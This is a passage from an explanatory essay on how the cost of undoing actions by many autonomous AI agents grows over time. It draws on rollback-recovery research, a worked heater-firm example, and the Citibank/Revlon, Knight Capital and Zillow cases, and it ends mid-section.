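# The growing cost of reversing the actions of many autonomous agents

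## What does it mean to reverse the actions of many agents?

An agent is a program, person or firm that chooses and carries out actions. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to take actions such as changing a database, sending a message or paying an invoice. Agents form a collective when their actions use or respond to one another's results, whether or not one party controls them all. In a collective, a mistake becomes harder to correct with each later action that depends on it and each effect that reaches someone outside the collective.

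Much of what people know about this problem predates AI agents. Database researchers worked out decades ago how a computer system can return to an earlier state after a failure, and which actions it cannot undo. Economists have studied technologies that persist because leaving them costs too much. Organisational scholars have asked since the late 1970s why people keep putting money into failing projects, and stock exchanges have rules for halting trading when prices move too fast. These older questions now apply to AI agents, because a company can let many programs buy, publish and pay at machine speed with nobody approving each step.

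### Ten agents and one wrong forecast

Imagine a firm that makes portable heaters and leaves its purchasing to ten AI agents. One morning, a forecasting program predicts that the firm will sell 50,000 heaters next winter. The right number is 5,000, but someone typed an extra zero into the sales data. Six agents each order one component from a different supplier. A seventh pays each supplier a £12,000 deposit as soon as that supplier confirms the order. An eighth and a ninth book a lorry for each confirmed delivery. Once all six deliveries have a lorry, the tenth announces the heater to retailers, with a launch date and a quantity.

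By ten o'clock the agents have sent all six orders. Two suppliers have confirmed, so the agents have paid two deposits and booked lorries for two deliveries. The announcement is still a draft. By nine the next morning the agents have finished. They have paid all six deposits, booked lorries for all six deliveries and sent out the announcement. Suppliers have started cutting metal, and retailers have begun to advertise.

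If someone now notices the extra zero, the firm can halt the agents, roll back its systems, compensate the people affected, or accept the result. It will probably need some combination of these.

A halt stops further actions but leaves completed ones in place. At ten o'clock a halt helps a good deal because it keeps four deposits in the bank and the announcement in draft. But it does not recall the six orders already in the suppliers' inboxes, and the suppliers will go on preparing parts until someone writes to them.

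Rollback restores a system to a state it saved earlier. The firm could return its forecast table, its ledger and the agents' plans to their state at nine o'clock. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's own context and beliefs, which its operator can always roll back, from the state of the world, which the operator can only partly restore. The database researcher Jim Gray made the same distinction long before there were AI agents. Lecture slides on his paper *The Transaction Concept* give a cash machine paying out money as an example of a "real" action, one that no database can undo. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave the examples of drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile.

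Rollback can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a text file, added a later edit by another writer, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other writer's work in all eight trials. Merging the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when both had changed the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. These were small tests on artificial files, so they cannot show how often rollback goes wrong in practice, but the heater firm could easily have the same problem. Restoring its ledger to nine o'clock would erase the record of the six orders, which the firm needs to cancel them. An agent restarted from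 that ledger might order the parts again.

Compensation is a new action, such as a refund, a cancellation or a published correction, that offsets an earlier action nobody can erase. It often has to accompany rollback. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson describe an email server they built, whose operator could repair a fault and then replay what users had done in the meantime. Even this server had to track and compensate for any inconsistencies that outsiders could see.

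The firm might also accept the result, keep parts for 50,000 heaters and sell them over several winters. This can be the cheapest course even when a better plan is available. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) assigns a penalty to every action that a revised plan changes, because supervisors and other agents have already relied on the old plan. When the penalty is high enough, keeping a patched and somewhat worse plan is better than switching to the best new one.

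### Adding up the cost

Reversal cost is everything people spend or lose in correcting a set of actions, including the harm that remains. It has six parts, and the table gives invented figures for the heater firm.

| Part of the reversal cost | Error caught after one hour | Error caught after one day |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agents | £500 | £1,000 |
| Finding what the error affected | £500 | £6,000 |
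| Undoing the agents' own state | £200 | £1,000 |
| Repairing dependent actions | £800 | £12,000 |
| Compensating outsiders | £3,000 | £90,000 |
| Remaining harm | £1,000 | £40,000 |
| Total | £6,000 | £150,000 |

Stopping the agents delays the ordinary purchases they also handle. Finding the affected actions is easy after an hour, when the log holds ten of them. A day later there are nineteen, mixed in with ordinary business, and staff must also call suppliers and retailers to learn how they responded. Repair means revising the firm's other plans, such as production shifts and budgets that assumed the larger quantity.

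After an hour, each supplier charges £500 to cancel and returns any deposit, while the lorry firm charges nothing. After a day, the suppliers keep all six deposits, which total £72,000. The lorry firm wants £8,000, and the retailers want £10,000 for their wasted advertising. The figure for the remaining harm is the least certain, since it represents retailers taking the firm's next announcement less seriously, which won't appear on any invoice.

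In this example, the total cost grows more than 25-fold in a day, mostly because of compensation and remaining harm. These rise from £4,000 to £130,000, partly because the agents kept adding actions that relied on the orders and partly because outsiders acted too. The cost of stopping the agents and finding and undoing their actions rises from £1,200 to £8,000.

The total also depends on whose losses count. The table counts the firm's losses. A supplier that keeps a £12,000 deposit gains what the firm loses, so a regulator adding up everyone's losses would leave out most of that payment and count the wasted metal and working hours instead.

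Zhai and colleagues use a narrower measure, which adds the cost of compensation to the cost of abandoned work. Where no compensation exists, they assign no cost and conclude that the agent cannot fully meet its revised goal. That is a sensible way to judge an agent's task, but a firm still suffers any remaining harm and has to compare it with the cost of other options, so the total should include that harm.

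### Degrees of reversibility

Classical research on automated planning treated reversibility as yes-or-no. According to *POLAR* (2026), an action counted as reversible if some sequence of later actions restored the starting state, and researchers have since moved to graded versions. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) ask whether an agent can undo an action within a given budget. In their example, a shopping agent has placed an order and wants to get back to having the item in the cart. Every step costs 1, except that returning a delivered item costs 10. Before shipping, the agent cancels, searches again and adds the item to the cart, which costs 3. After shipping, it must return the item first, which brings the cost to 12.

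Both numbers hold only if the agent is lucky. The item may sell out before the agent can add it, and the agent then has to search again. This can happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper bound, even though the agent will eventually succeed under the model's assumptions. The heater firm could face a similar problem if it cancels its large orders and then finds that a supplier has no room for a small one.

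How reversible an action is depends partly on who must consent. The heater firm can restore its own ledger without asking anyone, but it needs a supplier's agreement to cancel an order unless the contract already allows cancellation. In *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, Sandholm and Lesser proposed contracts for software agents that fix a penalty in advance, so that either side can leave by paying it. An agent that wants to leave may wait, hoping the other side will leave first and pay the penalty, a problem Sandholm and Lesser (2002) analysed in *Leveled-Commitment Contracting*. The contracts still raised every party's expected payoff, but two firms that both want to cancel could each delay for a while, and work on the unwanted parts would continue.

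How easily an action can be reversed also depends on time, and the deadline is often someone else's action. In the shopping example, the purchase is easy to reverse only until the seller ships the item. Some actions are never easy to reverse. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from AI agents' mistakes, that a file deleted with no backup is gone, so the means of recovery have to be in place before the agent acts.

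Reversals also differ in how completely they restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. The heater firm's draft announcement meets all three if the firm saved the earlier version. Once a retailer reads the published announcement, it no longer meets the third condition.

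Researchers disagree about how to classify such an action. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Both positions are reasonable, because correcting an error is different from undoing a disclosure. A correction cannot make retailers forget the wrong quantity, but it may give them the right one, which is all the firm needs to plan its deliveries.

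This ambiguity shows up in practice. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's proposals, 75 of the new ratings matched the originals and 67 were more severe. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might observe a change and who could repair it. One reviewer working with AI suggestions is weak evidence of how often people disagree, but the results do suggest that a tool's name is a poor guide to whether its effects are reversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The system's undo screen marks the effects it cannot reverse, so that users do not mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

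### Commitment cascades

A commitment cascade is a sequence in which one agent's hard-to-reverse action leads other agents to take hard-to-reverse actions that depend on it. The term has no settled use in research, and both words have other meanings. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), for example, uses "premature commitment" for an AI agent that settles too early on one interpretation of a task, which need not involve any outside action. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) comes closer, describing a hard-to-reverse action as perhaps the most common way for an agent to commit itself without anyone else's consent. An agent that does this is trying to influence others, whereas the heater firm's agents commit the firm by accident.

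In the heater example, the cascade begins when the deposits, the lorries and finally the announcement depend on orders that the firm can no longer withdraw for free. The forecast and the six orders come before the cascade. The forecast is a number in a table that anyone with access can correct, and the orders are all based on that number but don't depend on one another.

This separates it from a chain of errors in which nothing irreversible happens. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a false claim spreads among AI agents that reuse one another's messages. An agent has adopted the claim once its output relies on it, and the group has reached a "false consensus" once adoption stays above a set level for several rounds. Correcting such a group may be hard, but if the ten purchasing agents had only written plans for one another, the firm could have thrown the plans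 away and started again, losing some computing and staff time. One process can also lead to the other, since agents that share a false belief may then spend money because of it.

Economists' information cascades are also easier to break than commitment cascades. In those models, people copy earlier choices and disregard their own information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) stresses that a public signal no better than one person's private information can be enough to break the pattern. A commitment cascade is harder to break because even if the corrected forecast convinces all ten agents at once, the suppliers still have the deposits. The model in *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds* (2026) is closer to a commitment cascade, since every agent that joins has adopted the action permanently. But its agents all adopt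 the same action, while the heater firm's agents take different actions that build on one another.

A commitment cascade also differs from escalation of commitment, which *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) describes as decision makers' tendency to persist in a failing course of action. People who escalate continue despite bad news, whereas the agent that books the lorries has had no bad news and has no earlier investment to defend. It books them because it sees a confirmed order.

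After such a sequence, the firm has to examine the footprint of the mistake, which is the faulty action together with every later action that depends on it, directly or indirectly. The forecast's footprint includes all nineteen later actions. If only one order had been wrong, its footprint would be that order, its deposit, its lorry and the announcement. Tewari uses the term for broken plans and treats the footprint as an upper limit on the real damage, because a substitute can sometimes save what depends on the broken part. For example, if another supplier can deliver the component on time, the announcement can stand.

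The definition applies whether or not there was a mistake. If the forecast had been correct, the same nineteen actions would have been an ordinary product launch, and the suppliers' reluctance to release the firm from its orders would have protected both sides.

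## How does the cost of reversal grow with the number of linked actions?

Ten later actions depended on the heater firm's wrong forecast after an hour, and nineteen did after a day. The number grew slowly because the agents had only one product to launch and ran out of things to do. A larger collective with a steady flow of work would keep adding dependent actions. How much it would have to correct depends on how its actions rely on one another, how fast the agents work and how long the mistake goes unnoticed.

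Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the agents are programs that exchange messages and the mistake is a crash. Even there, undoing one program's work can force other programs to undo theirs.

### How rollback spreads

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes systems in which each program regularly saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint. A program that crashes restarts from a checkpoint and loses only the work it has done since.

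When programs exchange messages, rolling back one can force another to roll back too. Suppose a program sends a message, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint it saved before sending. The receiver now has a record of a message that the sender, in its restored state, never sent. No correct run of the system could produce that combination, so the receiver also has to return to a checkpoint from before the message arrived. If instead the sender has a record of a message that the receiver lacks, the mismatch is harmless, because the message could still be in transit.

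This is called rollback propagation. The example below follows the pattern of a three-program case in the survey, but the times are invented. Each program saves its state independently of the others, and messages arrive instantly.

| Program | Saves its state at | Sends messages at |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00, 9:30 | 9:05 and 9:35, to C |
| B | 9:00, 9:10, 9:40 | 9:15 and 9:45, to A |
| C | 9:00, 9:20, 9:50 | 9:25 and 9:55, to B |

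C crashes at 10:00 and restarts from its 9:50 checkpoint, which undoes the message it sent to B at 9:55. B has already received that message, so B goes back to its 9:40 checkpoint. This undoes the message B sent to A at 9:45, so A goes back to its 9:30 checkpoint.

C's 9:50 checkpoint includes A's 9:35 message, which the restored A has not yet sent, so C has to go back to its 9:20 checkpoint. That cancels C's 9:25 message and sends B back to 9:10, which cancels B's 9:15 message and sends A back to 9:00. This cancels A's 9:05 message and sends C back to 9:00 as well. The cascade stops there because B had received nothing by 9:10.

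The most recent set of checkpoints that fit together is called the recovery line. Here it is 9:00 for A and C and 9:10 for B. The three programs lose 170 of their combined 180 minutes of work, although only one crashed and its latest checkpoint was ten minutes old. Computer scientists call it the domino effect when a cascade goes all the way back to the start, as this one nearly does.

Little of the discarded work depended on what C lost. A's message at 9:05, for example, did not depend on anything C did at 9:55. The programs lose such work because each can only restore a whole checkpoint, so a program that needs to undo one message must also undo everything else it has done since the checkpoint. Rollback can therefore destroy much more work than the mistake affected.

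Each program labels its messages with the interval between checkpoints in which it sent them, so that the system can find the recovery line after a crash. The system uses these labels to draw a graph of how the intervals are linked, marks the states that the crash wiped out, and then marks everything it can reach from them. The same search would find everything affected by an AI agent's mistake if someone had recorded the links, but an agent that reads a figure in a shared spreadsheet may leave no record of having done so.

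Keeping enough checkpoints also takes storage space. If programs save independently, a system of N programs may need to keep up to N(N+1)/2 checkpoints, even after deleting every one that could never be useful. That is 6 checkpoints for 3 programs and 5,050 for 100.

### Limiting the domino effect

The simplest remedy is for the programs to save together. One program, the coordinator, sends the others a request to save. Each program stops, waits for messages in transit to arrive, saves a provisional checkpoint and confirms that it has done so. Once all have confirmed, the coordinator signals them to keep the new checkpoints and delete the old ones. If A, B and C had done this at 9:50, each would have lost ten minutes of work in the crash, or thirty minutes in total. In a large system, only the programs that have exchanged messages with the coordinator since the last save, directly or through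 other programs, need to take part.

Elnozahy and colleagues judged coordinated checkpoints better overall than independent ones because, on the computers of the time, coordination added very little overhead compared with saving the data. But programs can coordinate only if someone can make them all pause. The heater firm could pause its own ten agents, but its suppliers would be very unlikely to stop their machines so that a customer could take a checkpoint.

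Another remedy is logging. Each program records every event it could not have predicted, such as the arrival of a message, and the order of these events. After a crash, it restarts from its own checkpoint and replays the log to return to its state before the crash. The other programs don't have to roll back, because the restarted program sends the same messages again. This only works if the program behaves identically given the same inputs. A language model may answer the same prompt differently the second time, so the log would have to include its answers too.

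A program can log each event before anything else relies on it, which slows the program down, or log events in the background and risk losing the last few entries. If those entries are lost in a crash, other programs may be left with messages that nobody can reproduce, and they must roll back too. All the commercial systems in the survey that logged messages used the slower method because it makes recovery simpler.

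Logging helps much less when an agent has made a mistake. The survey assumes that a failed program stops and loses its memory. An agent that has ordered parts for 50,000 heaters is still running, and replaying its log would repeat the order. Someone has to correct the forecast and recalculate everything that followed from it. The log still helps by showing what followed.

Even announcing a rollback can multiply the number of rollbacks. In some systems, a program that rolls back notifies the others, and any program that relied on the lost work rolls back and sends its own announcement. If the announcements arrive in an unlucky order, a program can roll back once for a neighbour's announcement and again for the crash that caused it. In the worst case, the first program to depend on the crashed one rolls back once, and the count doubles with each program after it, so the tenth rolls back 512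 times. Attaching the original crash notice to every later announcement prevents this, since each program then has the information to roll back far enough the first time. A firm correcting a wrong forecast could do something similar by telling everyone about the forecast, instead of letting each department report only its own cancelled orders.

### Why output should wait

All these methods assume that the programs can return to an earlier state, but the outside world cannot. Elnozahy and colleagues explain that before a program sends anything out, the system must therefore ensure that it can recover the state that produced the output after any later failure. This is the output commit problem. A billing program that ignored it might send a customer an invoice, crash, and restart with no record of the invoice.

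How long a program must wait before sending output depends on the recovery method. With coordinated checkpoints, every program involved has to save before any of them can send, which the survey rates as very slow. A program that writes its log before doing anything else can send almost at once. For programs that save independently and keep no log, the survey lists output commit as impossible, presumably because a later cascade of rollbacks could return them to a point before they sent the output. The source of an input message may be unable to repeat it exactly, so the system should save the message before acting on it.

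With perfect logs, the heater firm could always have recovered the state in which its agents sent the six orders, but that state would still have contained the mistaken forecast of 50,000. To guard against mistakes as well as crashes, a system has to check output before releasing it. The firm could have held the orders until someone compared the forecast with last year's sales. For AI agents, *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back irreversible effects until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. *Cordon* (2026) points out that later checks can examine more of what an agent did but may come too late to prevent the harm.

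Waiting for checks also delays the work, by an amount that depends on how the actions are linked. Thirty ten-minute checks add five hours if each action relies on the one before it, but ten minutes if the actions are independent and enough people are free to check them all at once.

### Counting what depends on a broken action

Links between actions also determine how much one mistake puts in doubt. In November 2026 Tewari published a formula for this and called it the amplification law. It applies to any plan in which no action depends on itself, directly or indirectly.

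Take a plan of n actions and suppose that one of them is broken, with each equally likely to be the one. An action with r dependents has a footprint of 1 + r, because the footprint includes the broken action itself. To find the average, add up the dependents of all n actions and call the sum R. R is also the number of ordered pairs of actions in which the second depends on the first. This gives

average footprint = 1 + R/n

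If thirty actions are independent, R is zero and the average footprint is 1. If they form a single chain, the first action has 29 dependents, the second has 28, and so on down to none. These add up to 435, so the average footprint is 1 + 435/30, or 15.5. Splitting the thirty actions into three chains of ten gives 45 dependent pairs in each chain and 135 altogether, so the average falls to 5.5. The single chain is the worst case for thirty actions, because only one action in any pair can depend on the other, and the chain already links every pair.

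The average footprint increases with the length of the chains but not with their number. Sixty actions in a single chain have an average footprint of 30.5, but the same sixty split into six chains of ten have an average of 5.5. Tewari suggests that long chains are hard to avoid in travel plans, since a replacement flight may arrive too late for a visit the traveller had booked.

Software design researchers call the average footprint, expressed as a share of the whole plan, "propagation cost". *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, from 2006, used maps of dependencies to compare the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. However, the share can be misleading when estimating how much work a repair will take. The average footprint is 18 per cent of the plan for three chains of ten actions and 1.8 per cent for thirty such chains, but in both cases someone has to look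 at an average of 5.5 actions.

The formula is simple counting and needs no data. Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, checked it by computer on 600 random plans and ran no tests on working agents. The assumption that every action is equally likely to be the broken one does need evidence. The heater firm's plan had twenty actions and 43 dependent pairs, so its average footprint was only 3.15 actions, but the action that went wrong was the forecast, which had a footprint of all twenty.

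With several broken actions, the formula gives only an upper limit, because their footprints overlap. The footprints of two randomly chosen broken actions in a chain of thirty add up to 31 actions on average, which is more than the whole chain. But the later action's footprint lies entirely within the earlier one's, so their combined footprint averages about 20.7.

### When one action prompts several more

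A plan has a fixed number of actions, but agents can also create work for one another. Suppose each action prompts two more in the next round. One mistaken action then leads to 2 others, then 4, then 8. After five rounds there are 63 actions, counting the first, and after ten there are 2,047. The table compares this growth with the plans above.

| Pattern | Actions | Dependent pairs (R) | Average footprint | Largest footprint |
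|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent actions | 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three chains of ten | 30 | 135 | 5.5 | 10 |
| One chain | 30 | 435 | 15.5 | 30 |
| Heater firm | 20 | 43 | 3.15 | 20 |
| Doubling, five rounds | 63 | 258 | 5.1 | 63 |
| Doubling, ten rounds | 2,047 | 18,434 | 10.0 | 2,047 |

In the doubling patterns, the average mistake affects few actions because about half of all the actions are in the last round, where nothing depends on them yet. But a mistake in the first action affects all 2,047. Someone who relied on the average alone would think a branching collective is safer than a chain of thirty actions.

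Whether the growth continues depends on how many further actions each action prompts on average. If the average is 0.9, a mistake leads to about ten actions in total, however long the agents run. If it is 1.1, the total reaches about 1,280 after fifty rounds and keeps growing. The two groups of agents would be hard to tell apart in the first few rounds.

Researchers met this problem in large simulations. In the early 1980s David Jefferson and Henry Sowizral developed Time Warp, a method that splits a simulation among many programs and lets each run ahead without waiting for the others. When a program finds that it has run ahead on wrong assumptions, it rolls back and has to cancel the messages it sent. As Jefferson describes in *Parallel Discrete Event Simulation* (Fujimoto, Bagrodia and colleagues, 2017), the receivers may already have acted on those messages and sent wrong messages of their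 own, so the tree of consequences can grow exponentially while the programs are still trying to cancel it.

Their solution was the antimessage, a copy of the original message with a negative sign. If the receiver has not yet acted on the original, the two cancel out. If it has, it rolls back and sends antimessages for every message it sent as a result. In 1988, a combat simulation that had taken 1.4 hours ran in 5.3 minutes on 32 processors using this method. Every program in the simulation could roll back and obeyed the antimessages it received. But when the heater firm writes to a supplier to cancel an order, the supplier may refuse, and it cannot restore the metal it has already cut.

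Corrections can fall behind even when programs carry them out as instructed. In *An Analysis of Rollback-Based Simulation*, Lubachevsky, Shwartz and Weiss (1991) used branching processes to study when rollback becomes unstable. They found that a small change in conditions could make a stable simulation unstable. A simulation could also run quickly for a while and then suddenly slow down, and a method that was efficient in a small system could become inefficient in a large one. A successful trial with ten agents is therefore weak evidence that corrections will keep up with a thousand. They also designed a version called Filtered Rollback and proved that it avoids these failures under certain assumptions.

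### What a late discovery adds

The number of rounds depends on how long the mistake goes unnoticed. If 100 agents each take two actions a minute and someone discovers a mistake after 45 minutes, the agents have taken 9,000 actions since it happened. The footprint will usually be smaller, because most of those actions may have nothing to do with the mistake. If one in twenty relied on it, the footprint is 450 actions, but someone still has to find them among the 9,000.

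At a steady pace, finding the mistake 10 per cent sooner saves 10 per cent of the work, so the total falls from 9,000 to 8,100. If the number of new actions doubles each round, finding it sooner can save far more. With rounds of four and a half minutes, there are ten rounds in 45 minutes and 2,047 affected actions. Finding the mistake one round earlier, which is also 10 per cent sooner, leaves 1,023.

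Doubling can't continue indefinitely, because the agents can take only a limited number of actions at a time. Suppose each mistaken action prompts two more in the next half-minute. The 100 agents can take 100 actions in that time, so after about three and a half minutes they are all busy with the consequences. From then on, the footprint grows by 200 actions a minute. After 45 minutes, it contains about 8,400 of the 9,000 actions taken, and many more mistaken tasks are queued. Cancelling those tasks takes almost no effort if someone halts the agents before they reach them.

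Agents may also keep acting while their earlier actions are being corrected. Suppose that staff and their software can review 300 actions a minute. If they halt the agents first, they can review all 9,000 actions in half an hour. If the agents keep adding 200 a minute, the review takes an hour and a half. If the reviewers can also handle only 200 a minute, the backlog never shrinks.

So a mistake's footprint can grow in different ways in the same collective. It stays bounded if the agents work in separate chains of limited length, or if each action prompts fewer than one other on average. It grows linearly if each action prompts exactly one more, or if the agents work at a constant rate and a fixed share of their work relies on the mistake. It grows faster than linearly only while each action prompts more than one other and the agents have spare capacity. Anyone who predicts exponential growth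 from a single mistake should be able to say which agents would do the extra work.

### From actions to money

A footprint shows which actions someone needs to check, but substitutes can keep some of them from needing changes. Suppose that at each link in a chain of thirty actions, there is a one-in-five chance that someone finds a substitute and the damage stops there. The average number of actions that need changing then falls from 15.5 to about 4.3, and it never rises above 5, even in a much longer chain. People may still have to check the other actions to find out where the damage stopped, so substitutes reduce the work of repair more than the work of investigation.

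Substitutes can run out, though. Another supplier may have room for an urgent order this morning but not tomorrow. A footprint estimated from a firm's own log may also be too small, because the log leaves out what suppliers and customers did in response.

The cost of reversal also depends on more than the number of actions. The heater firm's footprint less than doubled between the first hour and the end of the first day, but the cost of reversing it grew 25-fold. Some costs hardly depend on the number of actions. A single command can remove 9,000 mistaken rows from a database if nothing outside the database has used them, and one telephone call may cancel fifty orders with the same supplier.

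Each action can also cost more the longer it goes uncorrected. Suppose that the 100 agents' actions all rely on the mistake, and that each action adds ten pence to the bill for every minute it stands. After 45 minutes there are 9,000 actions, which have stood for 22.5 minutes on average, so the bill is £20,250. After 90 minutes there are twice as many actions and they have stood for twice as long on average, so doubling the delay quadruples the bill to £81,000, even without branching.

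## What makes financial, physical and reputational actions hard to take back?

How hard a late correction is also depends on the kind of action. The heater firm's wrong forecast led to three kinds. The deposits were financial actions because they moved money to the suppliers. The suppliers took physical actions when they cut metal for the parts. The announcement was reputational because it changed what retailers believed about the firm and its plans.

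Financial actions can be hard to reverse because whoever holds the money has to agree to return it, and may refuse. Money otherwise seems easier to restore than physical objects or reputations, since any pound can replace another and a bank can send it in seconds.

### Payments and finality

A payment or trade is final once neither side can cancel it alone. How soon that happens depends on the type of transaction. A customer who pays by card often has several months to dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card. If the bank accepts the dispute, it takes the money back from the seller through the card network, a process called a chargeback. The seller can contest the chargeback, but the bank doesn't need the seller's consent to begin it. A bank wire usually becomes final much sooner, and the sender then needs the recipient's consent or a court order to get the money back. A trade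 on a stock exchange binds both sides as soon as the exchange matches their orders, even though the shares and money change hands later.

Finality protects people who rely on a payment. If the heater firm could recall its deposits at any time, no supplier could safely spend them on metal. If the supplier had already passed the money on, its own suppliers might have to return it too, much as one program's rollback can force other programs to roll back. In 1991, New York's highest court endorsed finality for wire transfers, holding that a recipient who is owed money and does not know that a bank sent it by mistake should be able to treat the payment as complete.

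That ruling nearly cost Citibank half a billion dollars. The bank collected payments from the cosmetics company Revlon and passed them to the lenders behind a large loan. According to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit's appeal decision, Citibank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest on 11 August 2020. It also sent them $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole outstanding loan three years early. The bank's software sent payments out by default. To keep the $894 million inside the bank, staff had to fill in three fields, but they filled in only one. All three people who approved the transaction thought that one field was enough.

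An employee found the error the next morning, and Citibank began asking for its money back about twenty hours after the payment. Fund managers acting for roughly 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep it, because investors believed that Revlon was insolvent and its loans were trading at 20 to 30 per cent of face value. Returning $500 million in cash would have left the lenders with loans worth $100 million to $150 million.

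Citibank began suing within a week, and the trial court promptly barred the managers from moving the money so that it could still be recovered later. In February 2021 the judge ruled that the lenders could keep it, but the Second Circuit overturned that decision in September 2022. It found that the lenders were not entitled to the money because the loan was not yet due, and that there were enough warning signs to make a prudent investor ask whether the payment was a mistake. For example, the loan contract required advance notice of any early repayment, and the lenders had received none.

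After accidentally paying Revlon's lenders, Citibank recovered 43 per cent of the principal by asking for it, but waited 28 months for an agreement on the remaining $504 million. The last of the ten managers holding that money agreed to return their share in December 2022, as Bloomberg's *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory* reported. Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022) put the length of the litigation at more than two years.

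Two courts reached opposite conclusions on the same facts, so a firm that pays someone by mistake cannot count on winning a lawsuit to recover the money. New York law generally requires people to return mistaken payments, but it makes an exception for recipients who have relied on the money so heavily that repaying it would be unjust. The firm's case may therefore weaken with time, because someone who has spent the money on a building has a better argument for keeping it than someone who has left it in the bank.

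### Trades and price impact

Unlike Citibank, Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had no list of people to ask for a reversal after it accidentally made more than four million trades on 1 August 2012. The people on the other side of those trades had bought or sold at the going price.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated the accident. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician copied new code to only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The old function was originally designed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved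 the part that tracked how much had been filled and did not retest the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it therefore kept buying and selling long after it had filled them.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

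While the orders were still going out, staff tried to fix the problem by rolling back the software on the seven servers where the new code was working correctly. The earlier version contained the old function, so those servers began sending unwanted orders too. Halting the program would have been safer, but the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for stopping it when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. No automatic control enforced the $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, and the final positions were more than 3,000 times that limit.

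Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly mistaken prices, but this helped Knight very little. The Daily Maverick reported that the New York Stock Exchange would cancel trades in only six stocks, where the price had moved at least 30 per cent from its opening level. After a crash in May 2010, the exchanges had chosen a 60 per cent cutoff in a way that confused traders, a notice in the Federal Register (2010) acknowledged. They had since adopted clearer rules, which Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said had given the market certainty about which trades could stand, according to the law firm CMS (2012).

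This kind of cutoff depends on the price of a trade, whatever the reason for it. Someone who sold shares to Knight at an ordinary price could keep the money, even though Knight never meant to buy. Mistaken trades at absurd prices can be easier to reverse. The SEC describes a software error at Goldman Sachs that gave a batch of options orders a price of $1 each. About 1.5 million contracts changed hands within minutes of the market's opening, and the exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of the trades.

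Knight had to close its positions by trading instead, and large trades move prices. Suppose a firm accidentally buys a million shares that normally trade at £10 each, and every 100,000 shares it buys push the price up by 5p. The price climbs to £10.50, so the firm pays an average of £10.25 a share. When it stops buying, the price drifts back to £10. Selling the shares then pushes the price down to £9.50, so the firm receives an average of £9.75. It has lost 50p a share, or £500,000. Buying two million shares by mistake would quadruple the loss to £2 million, because the firm would lose £1 a share on twice as many shares.

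Studies of large trades usually find that each extra share moves the price slightly less than the one before. In that case, doubling a position makes it more than twice but less than four times as expensive to unwind.

Knight's own orders moved prices in this way. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Knight's final loss was about 7 per cent of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Popper (2012) reported most of that loss the next day, writing that Knight had lost $440 million selling the shares, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

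Selling more slowly would have reduced the price impact but left Knight exposed to other changes in the market. A 1 per cent fall in the shares it owned would have cost it $35 million. The same fall in the shares it had to buy back would have saved it $31.5 million, but these were shares in different companies, and their prices might not have moved together.

After getting rid of the positions, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). Other investors had also gained or lost money by trading at prices that Knight's orders had distorted, and Knight's later sales could not undo those gains and losses.

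### Houses that nobody wants to keep

Reversing a physical action means doing more physical work. Someone has to drive the lorry back, take out the new kitchen or restart the power station. When the action can't be reversed, as with the suppliers' cut metal, people can only find another use for the parts or sell them as scrap.

Buying a house is both a financial and a physical action, because a buyer who regrets the purchase still has a building to look after. Zillow, an American property website, bought, renovated and resold homes through Zillow Offers, relying partly on software to estimate their value. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report, gives the median error of its valuation model as 2.65 per cent for homes listed for sale and 7.26 per cent for other homes. Those figures are for estimates of a home's current value, but Zillow Offers needed to predict the sale price after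 renovation. In a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, the company said it needed to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead.

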